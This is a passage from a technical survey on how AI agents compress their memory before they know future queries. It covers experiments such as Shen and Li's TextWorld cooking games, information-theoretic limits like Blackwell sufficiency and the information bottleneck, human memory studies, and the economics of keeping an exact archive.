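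Existing summarisers can fall far short of these limits even when told what kind of question will follow. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether particular items were in the set. Answers based on the summary were only slightly more reliable than random guesses, and a Bloom filter of the same size made far fewer errors. A control experiment traced the errors to information lost in compaction. The comparison with the filter is a little unfair, because Tirmazi and colleagues leave open whether a language model could reliably decode a filter placed in its context.

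Knowing the task distribution can help almost as much as knowing the query. *The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) studies compression of the intermediate results that a model keeps for each token. In the paper's hard case, the model holds a lookup table, and the query either asks for one particular key or is a dummy. If the compressor is given that key in advance, it has to preserve only two outputs, even without being told which of the two queries will arrive. Otherwise it has to protect every entry, and halving the table's size then causes a large error on average.

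### From one known question to later ones

The first systematic comparison of the two kinds of compression for language models was by Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*. They took the reader as given and asked how low its average loss could be if a compressor shortened its prompts to an average fraction $R$ of their length. For each prompt $x$ and each shorter text $m$, let $D_{x,m}$ be the reader's expected loss and $R_{x,m}$ the fraction of the length that remains, both multiplied by the probability of the prompt. A compressor assigns probabilities to the shorter texts, and both averages are weighted sums of those probabilities. The best compressor is therefore the solution to a linear program, which has the equivalent form

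$$D^*(R)=\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{-\lambda R+\sum_x \min_m\big[D_{x,m}+\lambda R_{x,m}\big]\Big\}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily length is penalised. For a given $\lambda$, each prompt gets the shorter text with the lowest sum of loss and length penalty, and maximising over $\lambda$ finds the value that fits the budget. A query-aware compressor can choose a text separately for every pair of prompt and query, so its limit is never worse than that of a compressor that doesn't see the query.

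The calculation requires the reader's loss for every possible shorter text, so Nagle and colleagues could complete it only for very short prompts, strings of four to ten binary digits. They used seven questions, such as how many ones a string contains or whether it reads the same backwards. Most compression methods of the time were far from either limit. Only their own method, Adaptive QuerySelect, did better than the best possible query-agnostic compressor. It keeps each token whose estimated relevance to the question passes a threshold, so it can keep more tokens when a question needs them.

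On ten short prompts in ordinary English, with four questions each, no method reached the query-agnostic limit, even those that saw the question. Better choices about what to keep would have helped these methods more than seeing the question did. The optimal compression also gave a much lower loss than the full prompt, with about 40% fewer tokens when it was query-agnostic and about 70% fewer when it was query-aware. This is possible because the limits are for a particular, imperfect reader, which extra text can mislead.

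Nagle and colleagues scored each compressed prompt on the question it was compressed for. An agent usually needs its memory for later questions too. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, gave a compressor one question about a paragraph and then tested the result on other questions about the same paragraph. For a paragraph about the poet Alexander Pushkin, the known question was whether he was a published and recognised author, so the compressor kept the two sentences about his early success. A later question asked what was happening to him in 1820. The correct answer was that the government was transferring him from the capital. The model assigned that answer a probability of 0.99 when it had the full paragraph and 0.00 when it had only the two sentences.

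Yao and colleagues tested compression on 300 paragraphs with 3,355 questions. When the compressor kept a quarter of the tokens, choosing sentences for the known question improved accuracy on that question by 11.4 percentage points over deleting sentences at random. On later questions, the difference was −0.4 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 0.6. That average combines a gain of 4.3 points on later questions that shared evidence with the known one and a loss of 2.9 points on those that did not. A summary made for a known question can therefore reasonably be expected to help with later questions only to the extent that they depend on the same facts.

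LLMLingua-2, which compresses text without using the question, did much better on later questions, beating random sentence deletion by 12.5 points. It deletes individual words, starting with those that carry little meaning, and kept 48% of the content words in the relevant evidence, compared with 26% for random deletion. But its lead depends on the task. In recorded sessions of agents using tools, where later steps needed exact identifiers, choosing whole sentences had a detectable advantage over random deletion and LLMLingua-2 did not.

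### Separating a small budget from a poor choice

When an agent with a short memory fails, the memory may have been too small for the facts it needed, or the writer may have filled it with the wrong ones. Shen and Li (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*, measure these two causes separately. Their agent has no archive. At every step, the writer combines the previous memory with the latest observation into a new memory of at most 128 tokens, and the reader acts on that memory and what it can currently see.

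They measure the reader's log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next action. Write $L(H)$ for the log loss with the full history, $L(M)$ for the log loss with the memory, and $L(M')$ for the log loss with a memory of the same size written in hindsight. Then

$$L(M)-L(H)=\underbrace{L(M')-L(H)}_{\text{budget loss}}+\underbrace{L(M)-L(M')}_{\text{write-time regret}}$$

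For the hindsight memory, the writer reads the whole history at the moment of decision and writes eight summaries. Shen and Li keep the summary from which the reader assigns the highest probability to the correct action.

The tests used TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures. In each game, the agent has to prepare a meal with three ingredients in a building of 6, 9 or 12 rooms, and a single wrong cut or cooking method loses the game. A script first visits every room and reads the recipe in a cookbook. It then wanders for 0, 10, 20 or 40 steps through rooms it has already seen. The writer keeps rewriting the memory during these steps, and then the reader takes over. The reader and writer were versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Shen and Li had trained the reader to play well, and it won 97.8% of the validation games when given the full history.

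The table shows the percentage of 90 test games that the reader won with different memories.

| Memory of at most 128 tokens | No delay | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True facts from the game | 98.9 | 100 | 98.9 | 97.8 |
| Plain summary | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| List of beliefs with certainty labels | 11.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed slots for progress, actions and observations | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
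| Summary with a hand-written rule | 14.4 | 6.7 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Summary by the trained writer | 10.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Software supplied the true facts, which took about 47 tokens on average, so the budget was ample. No prompted writer won more than 17% of games in any run with 128 tokens. In the validation games, budget loss was close to zero, while write-time regret was between 0.5 and 1.8 nats for the four prompted writers. A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, and each extra nat divides the probability that the reader gives the correct action by about 2.7.

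Regret also grew with delay, from an average of 0.61 nats when the decisive observation was one to four steps old to about 2 nats when it was ten or more steps old. Most of the increase came within the first ten rewrites. Shen and Li had first placed the walk before the cookbook, where it made no consistent difference. In that order, the agent read the recipe just before needing it, and the walk itself showed the writer again what each room contained. Extra steps create a real delay only if they come after the agent has seen the fact and don't show it again.

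In one game, the recipe called for chopped and roasted red pepper, carrot and banana. The first memory after the cookbook still listed these instructions. Forty steps later, the memory described a driveway, a living room and some doors, but no longer included the recipe. The reader eventually fried the carrot on the stove, which lost the game.

Some write-time regret is unavoidable, because the hindsight memory has to serve only one known decision, while the real memory has to serve all the decisions still to come. With eight facts and a one-bit memory, a hindsight memory is always right, but even the best memory written in advance is wrong 36% of the time. The split counts that whole difference as write-time regret.

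In the cooking games, however, little of the regret seems unavoidable in this way. Where Shen and Li could identify the most important passage for a decision, it was the cookbook 83% of the time. The writer had read the recipe before the walk and had every reason to keep it. Shen and Li acknowledge that the delayed games test whether a writer can keep something it knows to be relevant more than whether it can foresee what will matter. The true facts also included inside knowledge, such as the route to the next room the agent needed.

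### Training the writer from the reader's loss

Since the budget was sufficient, better writing should help. Shen and Li's training method, which they call DSSR, changes only the writer. At selected steps, the writer produces several candidate memories. The method scores each one by how well the reader would make up to 12 of the decisions in the next 40 steps:

$$S(z)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{u\in T}\log p(a_u^*\mid z_u,o_u)$$

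Here $z$ is the candidate, $T$ is the set of later decisions, $a_u^*$ is the correct action at step $u$, and $o_u$ is what the agent can see at that step. The memory $z_u$ is what remains of the candidate after the writer rewrites it at every step up to $u$. The writer first learns to imitate the best candidates. In later rounds, it trains on pairs of candidates to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.

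The repeated rewriting is essential to the score. A simpler score, which gives the reader the candidate followed by the original text of the later steps, rewards a candidate for facts that the writer would drop two steps later. Shen and Li took 200 points in recorded games, wrote eight candidates at each and played all 1,600 games to the end. The simpler score had a correlation of at most 0.07 with the outcome. With rewriting, the correlation was 0.48 when the walk came before the cookbook and 0.26 when it came after.

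In the test games without a delay, training the writer raised the reader's win rate by 7.0 percentage points, with an interval from 1.9 to 12.2. The gain is real but small. The reader still won only about one game in ten, and untrained writers that used a list of beliefs or fixed slots did equally well. The three training runs won 3.3%, 15.6% and 12.2% of games, and the weakest was no better than the untrained writer. The interval accounts for variation between games but not between runs, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

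At longer delays, the method failed the tests that Shen and Li had set in advance. They had hoped for a lead of at least 8 points over the best prompted writer at delays of 20 and 40 steps, and a 40% reduction in regret. The lead was 0.9 points, and regret fell by 2%, well within the margin of error.

### Why the training fails at long delays

Shen and Li trace the failure to credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier choice deserves credit for a later result. A fact can inform a distant decision only if every rewrite in between preserves it. If each rewrite has a 90% chance of keeping the recipe, the chance that it survives 40 rewrites is 1.5%. Making one of those rewrites perfect raises the chance only to 1.6%, so the score for that rewrite barely changes. Improving all 40 to 99% would raise the chance to 67%, but the training compares one rewrite at a time, so it barely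 rewards the consistent habit that produces this gain.

The training data fit this explanation. At 51% of the steps sampled after the agent had read the cookbook, no candidate contained any of the recipe's instructions, because the previous memory had already lost them. The method therefore had no better candidate to choose at those steps. In the 9% of cases where candidates differed in how much of the recipe they kept, the more complete one scored higher 28% of the time and the less complete one 29% of the time. The current writer was going to drop the recipe anyway, so keeping it for one more step did not raise the score.

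Shen and Li tried to avoid the problem by training only on steps where some of the recipe remained. This produced the trained writer in the table, but regret at long delays did not change. They suggest scoring each candidate as if later rewrites will keep what it keeps, or starting with short delays and gradually lengthening them.

The hand-written rule avoids the problem because it applies at every rewrite. The rule was to always keep the locations of food, tools and appliances, which doors and containers were open, and how the rooms connected. With a 256-token summary written under this rule, the agent won 30% of test games without a delay and 15.6% after a delay of 40 steps. All these results come from models with about 4 billion parameters. The models in current commercial agents are far stronger and may be much better at copying a recipe forward, but their chance of keeping it would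 still fall with each rewrite, only more slowly.

Sometimes a writer drops a fact because nobody can yet tell that it matters. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) examines chains of agents in which each works for a while and then leaves a note for the next. If a rule takes several agents' worth of observations to work out, the early agents see only puzzling details and leave them out of their notes, so later agents cannot combine those details with their own observations. The loss disappeared when a single agent could learn the rule during its own turn. Rewording the request to the writer did not help, whereas Shen and Li's rule did, presumably because they already knew what the game would require. A longer note helped, and the same writer did far better when it could read the original record instead of only the previous note.

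## Can one summary serve every future use?

A writer that cannot tell what will matter could try to write a memory that works for any use. This kind of compression is called "universal", but the word has three meanings. A universal code stores a record exactly, in close to the fewest possible bits, even when the kind of record isn't known in advance. A memory can also be universal if it supports decisions as good as those based on the full history, in every possible decision problem. In the weakest sense, a memory is universal if it serves every task in some wide but limited class.

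### Codes for any kind of record

In the earlier example, an exact log of 1,000 independent tests took about 469 bits on average, but only because the writer knew that 90% of tests pass. A writer that doesn't know the pass rate can first record the number of passes, which takes about 10 bits, and then which of the logs with that many passes occurred, which takes about 464 more. Not knowing the pass rate adds only about five bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that universal coding is the basis of most practical data compression.

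A code like this is universal in the sense that it works for records from any source. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote that a communication system "must be designed to operate for each possible selection", meaning every message that someone might send. The reader recovers the whole record and can put it to any later use, but the record has to fit in the memory. If it doesn't fit in a budget of 200 bits, the code provides no way to choose what to drop.

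Kolmogorov complexity does without probabilities altogether. The complexity of a record is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it and stops. Andrei Kolmogorov thought that probabilities suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but saw no clear way to apply them to a novel, and an agent's single long history is more like a novel. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, extend the idea to lossy compression. For a single record $x$, the fewest bits that keep the distortion within $\delta$ are

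$$r_x(\delta)=\min\{C(y):\ d(x,y)\le\delta\}$$

where $C(y)$ is the complexity of the stored version $y$. They prove that this curve can take almost any shape, depending on the record, so halving the budget may do little harm to one history and ruin another. No program can calculate $C$ in general. More importantly, the formula still contains a distortion measure $d$, and someone has to choose it.

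### As good as the history for every decision

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as useful as another, whatever the user has to decide. Source B is a "garbling" of source A if someone with A can process its reports, perhaps adding random noise, to produce an imitation that statistically matches B in every possible state of the world. A is then at least as good as B for every decision problem, because anyone with A can produce the imitation and act on it. Blackwell's theorem also includes the harder converse, that if no such imitation exists, B does better than A in at least one decision problem.

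Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. In the three-project example, a reader with a note of Quince's status always answers a query about Quince correctly, but is wrong a quarter of the time about whether Verbena can go out. With the note about Verbena, the error rates are reversed. Neither note is a garbling of the other, so neither is better for every use.

A memory is a garbling of the history. It is as good as the history for every decision about some facts $Y$ only if a reader can use the memory alone to generate a history that has the same statistical relationship to $Y$ as the real one. Statisticians call such a memory a sufficient statistic for $Y$. Suppose an agent has run an unreliable test 1,000 times and wants to know its failure rate. If the runs are independent, the number of failures is sufficient. A reader that knows there were 100 failures can generate a history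 by placing them at random among the 1,000 runs. Knowing the real order wouldn't improve any decision about the failure rate, because every order of those 100 failures is equally likely whatever the rate is. The count takes about 10 bits to store, a small fraction of the log's size.

The count is sufficient only for the failure rate, so a reader asked whether run 17 failed would have to guess. In general, two histories can share a memory state without harming any decision about $Y$ only if they give $Y$ exactly the same probabilities. Suppose one history implies a 30% chance that a release will crash, and another, equally likely, implies 40%. A query then asks whether to buy insurance that costs 35 and pays 100 after a crash. A reader that can tell the histories apart buys only when the chance is 40%, and gains 2.5 on average. A reader that can't tell them apart sees a 35% chance and gains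 nothing on average, whether or not it buys. Some loss like this is possible however close the two chances are, because the insurance can always be priced between them.

To avoid loss in every decision problem, an agent must keep its exact probabilities for every fact that a decision could depend on. Those facts include the contents of the history itself, because a query could require, for example, the fourth word of turn 12. If queries are unrestricted, a memory is as good as the history only if the reader can rebuild the whole history from it.

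Lucien Le Cam's concept of deficiency, from the 1960s, allows a memory to fall slightly short of this standard. Let $P_y$ be the distribution of real histories when the state of the world is $y$, and $P'_y$ the distribution of the histories that a reader invents from the memory. The deficiency is

$$\min\ \max_y\ \mathrm{TV}(P'_y,P_y)$$

where the minimum is over all ways of inventing histories. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If all losses are between 0 and 1, the deficiency is the largest decision loss that the memory can cause, over all decision problems and all probabilities the agent might give to the states.

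The deficiency is 1/2 for the note about Quince, because the reader must guess Rue's status. It is 2/3 for the note about Verbena, because three histories remain possible when Verbena can't go out. The note about Verbena was worth twice as much for the original tasks, but the note about Quince is safer when the task could be anything.

Deficiency is too strict for a rich history. Suppose a record has 1,000 independent fair bits and the memory keeps the first 990. The reader can answer 99.5% of questions about single bits correctly, yet the deficiency is 0.999, because one possible task is to repeat the whole record without error.

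### Log loss as a stand-in for unknown losses

An agent may know which facts will matter but not how much harm a mistake about them would do. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, describe a weather forecaster in this position, whose users will judge the forecasts in different ways. They recommend minimising log loss, the measure Shen and Li used for their reader.

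Suppose the true chance of rain is $p$ and the forecast is $q$. The extra log loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $q$. Painsky and Wornell prove that, for any smooth, convex loss that rewards honest forecasts, the extra loss is at most a constant times this divergence, and the constant depends only on the loss. For squared error, the extra loss is $(p-q)^2$, which is never more than the divergence in nats. A forecaster that does well on log loss will therefore do reasonably well on all these losses, although the guarantee may be loose.

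Under log loss, the reader's best forecast is its own probabilities for $Y$, and the decision loss equals $I(Y;H\mid M,Q)$, the information about $Y$ that the history would give a reader who already has the memory and the query.

This quantity also bounds the decision loss when the reader must choose an action instead of stating a probability. Suppose all losses are between 0 and 1. A reader that has only the memory and the query can sample a history $H'$ from the conditional distribution of histories given both, then take the action that would be best if $H'$ were the true history. The best possible reader does at least as well, so any upper bound on this method's loss also applies to the best reader.

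For a given memory and query, $H'$ has the same distribution as the real history, but it has no link to $Y$ beyond what the memory and query reveal. The expected loss with the real history is an average over pairs $(Y,H)$, and the expected loss with the imaginary one is an average of the same function over pairs $(Y,H')$. The function is always between 0 and 1, so the two averages differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality states that this distance is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here the divergence is the mutual information between $Y$ and $H$, given the memory and query. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so over all memories and queries

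$$D(M)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;H\mid M,Q)}$$

with the information in nats.

*Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) derives bounds of the same form for a learner. It bounds the gap between the best predictions from limited data and the best predictions by someone who knows the true model, using the information that the true model would add. The learner is missing facts it has never seen, rather than facts it has discarded, as the agent has. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) studies the loss from deciding with a degraded copy of the data, which is decision loss. It generalises an earlier bound based on mutual information, which becomes the one above when losses are between 0 and 1. Other divergences give tighter bounds in some examples.

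Because of the square root, the bound is small only when the memory loses very little information about $Y$. To guarantee a decision loss of at most 0.01, the memory can lose only 0.0002 nats. Once it has lost two nats, the bound is 1 and no longer limits the loss. But for weak clues, the bound can't be made much tighter. Suppose $Y$ is equally likely to be yes or no, and a clue to it is right 55% of the time. The clue carries about 0.005 nats, so the bound allows a decision loss of about 0.05. Losing the clue raises the reader's error rate from 45% to 50%, so the actual loss is also 0.05.

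The converse fails, because a memory can lose much information about $Y$ and cause no decision loss. Suppose the history records the exact size of a file, which is equally likely to be any whole number of bytes up to a million, and the only decision is whether to copy the file to a disk with plenty of room. Dropping the size loses 13.8 nats but doesn't affect the decision. A writer that minimises lost information protects the agent against every bounded loss, but it uses part of its budget on details like this one.

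### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, turns log loss into a method of compression. The user names a relevant quantity $Y$, and the method looks for the memory that minimises

$$I(H;M)-\beta\,I(M;Y)$$

The first term is the number of bits the memory carries about the history, and the second rewards bits about $Y$. A larger $\beta$ favours relevance over brevity. *Semantic Compression of Episodic Memories* (Nagy, Török and Orbán, 2018) gives the implied distortion measure, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of $Y$ given the history and those given the memory. This is the extra log loss from forecasting $Y$ with the memory rather than the history. The bottleneck is therefore ordinary rate-distortion compression with log loss, and the square-root bound applies to it. But the user has to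 choose $Y$ before using the method.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) adapt the bottleneck to agents in *MemCoRe* by letting $Y$ be the evidence that a later query will need. They acknowledge that nobody can compute mutual information for text in practice, so their system uses a language model to judge whether each new observation repeats, complements or is unrelated to what is already in memory. The system also keeps the original words beside its summaries. On the LoCoMo conversations with GPT-4o-mini, its answers scored 43.8 for word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 42.0 for the next-best system. Since the system also has a new retrieval method, this small lead is weak evidence that the bottleneck itself helps.

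### Serving every task in a limited class

Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, found a way to cover many tasks without listing them. Each task is a fact $Y$ that a reader may have to predict from a compressed version $M$ of the data $X$. With $R$ as the lowest possible expected log loss, their distortion measure is the worst-case excess risk over a set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$:

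$$\sup_{Y\in\mathcal{T}}\big(R[Y\mid M]-R[Y\mid X]\big)$$

The user defines the set by stating which transformations of the data should never matter, such as a small rotation of a photograph or a change in its brightness. Two inputs are equivalent if they differ only by such transformations. A task belongs to the set if its answer has the same probability distribution for any two equivalent inputs.

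The key to the theory is a function that Dubois and colleagues call a maximal invariant, written here as $T$. It gives equivalent inputs the same value and all other pairs different values, so it works as a label for each group of equivalent inputs. A reader that knows the label can do every task in the set as well as a reader with the original data. Predicting the label is itself a task in the set, and no other task suffers more from compression. The worst-case excess risk is therefore the uncertainty about the label that remains after reading the memory. To keep it within $\delta$ bits, the memory needs

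$$\mathrm{Rate}(\delta)=\mathrm{H}[T(X)]-\delta$$

bits, where $\mathrm{H}[\cdot]$ is entropy. If $\delta$ is at least as large as the entropy of the label, no memory is necessary.

An exact record of 1,000 fair coin tosses needs 1,000 bits. If no task depends on the order of the tosses, the memory can store just the number of heads, which is a maximal invariant. This number is almost always between 450 and 550, and its entropy is about 6 bits. A user who accepts one extra bit of log loss on the worst task can reduce the memory to about 5 bits.

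For images, nobody can write down the maximal invariant, so Dubois and colleagues train neural networks on examples of inputs that count as equivalent. One experiment used small pictures of handwritten digits and three sets of transformations that left the digit unchanged, each discarding more of the picture than the last. The compressed pictures took 185.3, 79.0 and 5.7 bits. Storing only which digit the picture shows takes 3.3 bits.

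Their largest savings came from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP treats an image and its caption as equivalent, so its internal description of an image keeps roughly the information a detailed caption would contain. Dubois and colleagues left CLIP unchanged, trained a small compressor for its descriptions, and tested the result on eight sets of images the compressor had not been trained on. The table shows four of them.

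| Images | Bits per image, JPEG | Bits per image, compressed | Accuracy from CLIP's full description | Accuracy from the compressed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 1,490,000 | 1,350 | 76.5% | 76.3% |
| Cars | 192,000 | 1,470 | 80.8% | 79.6% |
| PCam (tissue samples) | 96,000 | 1,490 | 84.5% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR10 (tiny pictures) | 10,500 | 1,410 | 95.3% | 95.2% |

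On ImageNet, the compressed descriptions are 1,104 times smaller than the JPEG files, and predictions from them are about as accurate as those of a strong conventional model given the uncompressed images, at 76.1%. Most of the reduction comes from CLIP, whose full descriptions are already about 98 times smaller than the JPEG files. The reduction depends heavily on the size of the original files and is only sevenfold for CIFAR10. Accuracy fell most on the tissue samples, which differ most from the kind of photograph people caption.

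Dubois and colleagues never assign probabilities to tasks, but the user still makes an assumption about future use when choosing the transformations, because that choice fixes in advance which differences no task will ever need. In the digit experiment, that choice alone changed the size of the memory by a factor of more than 30. If the choice is wrong, the discarded information cannot be recovered from the memory. For example, Dubois and colleagues note that it may be impossible to trace the outline of each object in an image from a description that keeps only what a caption would include. They suggest keeping one original copy and using the compressed version wherever people would otherwise make duplicates.

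The formula also treats all the remaining distinctions alike. Dropping any one bit of the label adds one bit to the worst-case loss, whether that bit records a nut allergy or a preference for the aisle seat. The method can show that a memory is too small for its class of tasks, but it can't help a writer choose between the two facts when only one fits.

A safe set of transformations is harder to name for an agent's history than for a photograph. Many questions about a project don't depend on the order of events, but some do. If a user says "use tabs" and later "use spaces", a writer that ignores order produces the same memory for this history as for its reverse, and the reader can't tell which rule is in force. Rewording that preserves the meaning is a better candidate, provided no query will ask for an exact quotation.

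### A learned model of the world

People also have to store their experiences before they know what they will need. *Statistical Mechanics of Semantic Compression* (2025) describes experiments over days and months in which people forgot the surface form of a text much faster than its meaning. Nagy and colleagues (2018) explain this kind of forgetting with rate-distortion theory. They propose that people learn a model of how the world produces what they see and hear. A memory of an event stores the model's interpretation, such as "a pair of glasses", and the model supplies likely details at recall. The learned model thus provides the distortion measure, in which a change to the memory is serious if it alters the interpretation and minor otherwise.

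In *Optimal forgetting*, Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020) tested the proposal with variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct the input from that code. Their first test used an experiment in which people see a chess position for less than ten seconds and then try to reconstruct it. Amateurs get about five pieces right and grandmasters nearly all of them, but the grandmasters' advantage shrinks greatly when the pieces are shuffled at random. Similarly, networks trained on more games reconstructed real positions much better but shuffled ones only a little better.

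The next test used lists of related words, such as "jazz", "concert" and "orchestra", that leave out the obvious common associate, "music". People recall the missing word about as often as the words they studied. A network trained on Wikipedia did too, but Nagy and colleagues had set its level of compression to produce that match. Better evidence came when they increased the compression to imitate a longer delay. Recall of the studied words fell, while the false memory persisted for a time before it also disappeared. Experiments with people show a similar pattern over delays of up to two months.

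They also repeated a 1932 experiment with ambiguous drawings. In the original, people saw two circles joined by a line, labeled either "eyeglasses" or "dumbbell", and later redrew the picture to look more like the labeled object. The networks distorted the drawings in the same direction, and did so more often under stronger compression. A later study, *A compressed code for memory discrimination* (2025), links stronger compression to more false alarms, in which people mistake a similar new image for one they have studied.

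These experiments are good evidence that people use learned regularities to compress what they experience. They are much weaker evidence that this is the best policy when future tasks are unknown, because none of them varied what people expected to need. Nagy and colleagues argue that a learner should be able to reconstruct as much of the data as it can, because it does not yet know which features its model of the world will require. They leave the effect of tasks to future work, but tasks do seem to affect what people remember. *Adaptive compression as a unifying framework for episodic and semantic memory* (Nagy, Orbán and Wu, 2025) cites experiments in which people who learned to sort objects into categories became better at remembering the features that defined the categories and worse at remembering the others.

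Filling gaps with likely details is risky for an agent. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (2026) presents a computer model of human memory that stores the gist of short stories. In one story, Jane oversleeps on her first day at work and arrives an hour late. The version rebuilt from the gist adds that she misses her alarm, has trouble finding the building and gets lost, which is all plausible but not in the story. The summary in An's experiment resembles this error, since a general preference for type hints is more typical of users than a rule with no exceptions.

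A learned model can also be wrong, and then compression destroys the evidence that would correct it. Nagy, Orbán and Wu describe someone learning to make coffee with an unfamiliar pot. The person remembers the type of bean and the grind, which seem to matter, and forgets the water temperature. Then the coffee tastes terrible because the water was too cold at the start. The earlier temperatures would have revealed the cause, but the person didn't keep them. Remembering whatever each possible explanation would need is also impractical, because four variables allow 543 possible patterns of cause and effect, and five allow about 29,000.

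*Graceful forgetting* (2025) similarly argues that any bit may turn out to be useful, if only by helping the learner find a better way to compress. Nagy, Orbán and Wu add that a fixed model would treat surprising details as noise and drop them first, whereas people tend to remember surprising events especially well. They propose that memory compresses ordinary events heavily and keeps surprising ones nearly raw, so that the learner can reinterpret them when its model changes. In a simulation they describe, artificial learners sorted unlabelled examples into categories. Learners that kept only their current model usually found too few categories unless the examples arrived in a helpful order. Keeping a small store of past examples as well greatly improved their results.

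## When is it better to keep the exact record?

An agent with a small context window can still keep its whole history in files outside that window. If a passage missing from its summary later turns out to matter, the agent can find it in those files, which would be impossible if it had kept only the summary.

Lin and colleagues connect this choice to the economics of irreversible decisions. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when its value in the wild state was still uncertain. Development is permanent, but preserving the area leaves the option to develop it later. If better information is coming, that option has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Deleting a history is also permanent, and information about which parts of it matter usually arrives afterwards.

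### The price of being able to look again

Suppose the agent may one day need a passage that its summary omits. Write $q$ for the chance of that need, $L$ for the loss from acting without the passage, $s$ for the chance that a search of the record finds it, $r$ for the cost of searching and reading, and $c$ for the cost of keeping the record, all in the same units. Without the record, the expected loss is $qL$. With it, the expected loss and cost together are $c+q\,(r+(1-s)L)$. Keeping the record is better when

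$$q\,(sL-r)>c$$

For example, a coding agent's summary states which database a team chose but not why. There is a 5% chance that someone reopens the decision, and working out the reasons again would take $200 of a programmer's time. Searching and reading the record costs $8 and recovers the reasons 80% of the time. The record is then worth 0.05 × (0.8 × 200 − 8) = $7.60. Storing a day's history, which takes up a few megabytes, costs less than a cent a year. If keeping the record cost one cent in total, it would be worth keeping whenever the chance of needing it was above about one in 15,000.

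This rule assumes that the agent searches whenever the need arises. Lin and colleagues prove a more general result for an agent that sees the query and then decides whether to read. If $G$ is the expected reduction in loss from reading, given what the agent knows at that point, the record is worth

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(G-r,\,0)\big]-c$$

In the example of the three linked projects, the memory holds Quince's status, and Rue's receipt is in an archive. The receipt is worth 1/8 if Quince is incomplete and 3/8 if it is complete. Reading it costs 1/4, and setting up the archive costs 1/32. An agent that reads the receipt only when Quince is complete gains 3/8 − 1/4 = 1/8 half the time, or 1/16 on average, so the archive has a net value of 1/32 after the setup cost. All of that value comes from being able to wait before deciding whether to read, since an agent that always read the receipt would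 gain nothing on average from reading and would lose the 1/32 setup cost.

An unreliable search reduces this value quickly. If more than one read in six fails, the archive is not worth setting up. An agent that already has the archive should still use it as long as fewer than one read in three fails, because the setup is already done.

Unreliable search matters most when an agent rarely needs a fact but would lose a lot without it. Another of Lin and colleagues' examples assigns a penalty of 1 to holding a fact in memory, 0.1 to an index entry pointing to it in the archive, and 0.02 to each lookup. If lookups always succeed, a fact that the agent needs 90% of the time, with a loss of 1 if it is missing, belongs in the archive, because the total penalty is about 0.12 instead of 1. If one lookup in five fails, a fact that the agent needs 1% of the time, with a loss of 1,000 if it is missing,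 belongs in memory, because the archive's average penalty would be about 2.1.

### Compression at reading time

An agent that keeps the exact record still has to compress it for each query, selecting a small part to show the reader because the context window is limited. But it makes that selection after seeing the query, so it avoids write-time regret. Wang (2026) points out in *Mnemon* that processing a history before the question arrives can lose information about the answer but never add any, whereas keeping an index beside the record loses nothing. Wang also notes that raw records alone are not enough, because the selection still has to fit a budget.

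An agent with an archive can also benefit from a memory that records where the answer is, even if it holds no part of the answer. Lin and colleagues describe an archive with four addresses, each holding an independent fair bit. The agent is later asked for the bit at one of them, the target, which it can recognise only by reading it. If it searches address by address, it needs one, two, three or four reads with equal probability, or 2.5 on average. If its memory contains the target's address, one read is enough. When the agent is allowed only one read, having the address reduces its chance of error from 3/8 to zero.

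The address reveals nothing about whether the bit is 0 or 1, so the mutual information between the memory and the answer is zero. A writer that minimised log loss as if the archive didn't exist would throw the pointer away. Decision loss gives the right result, provided the reader in the calculation has the same access to the archive as the real one. (If this were the only question that could ever come, the writer should store the answer, which takes one bit, instead of the address, which takes two.)

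In *Pre-Query Retention with Bounded Bit and Word Retrieval*, Singh and Singh (2026) work out how far an archive can shrink the memory when the reader may consult only a little of the archive. The archive holds the record, a string of bits, unchanged. The writer produces the memory before it knows the question, and the reader sees all of the memory but only a fixed number of archived bits. The reader must be able to answer any yes-or-no question about the record without error.

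For a 1,024-bit record and a single read, the smallest possible memory is 1,021 bits. With 16 reads, Singh and Singh's method needs 1,006 bits. Each bit that the reader can consult saves about one bit of memory, plus a small amount that grows extremely slowly with the length of the record. If each read returns a byte, each read saves exactly eight bits for any realistic record, and the best writer copies all the bytes that the reader won't consult. Tolerating a fixed error rate below one half changes these requirements by only a constant number of bits.

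The memory has to be this large because some questions depend on almost everything. One such question is whether an arbitrary selection of 500 bits contains an even number of ones. A reader that consults one of those bits must get the rest from memory.

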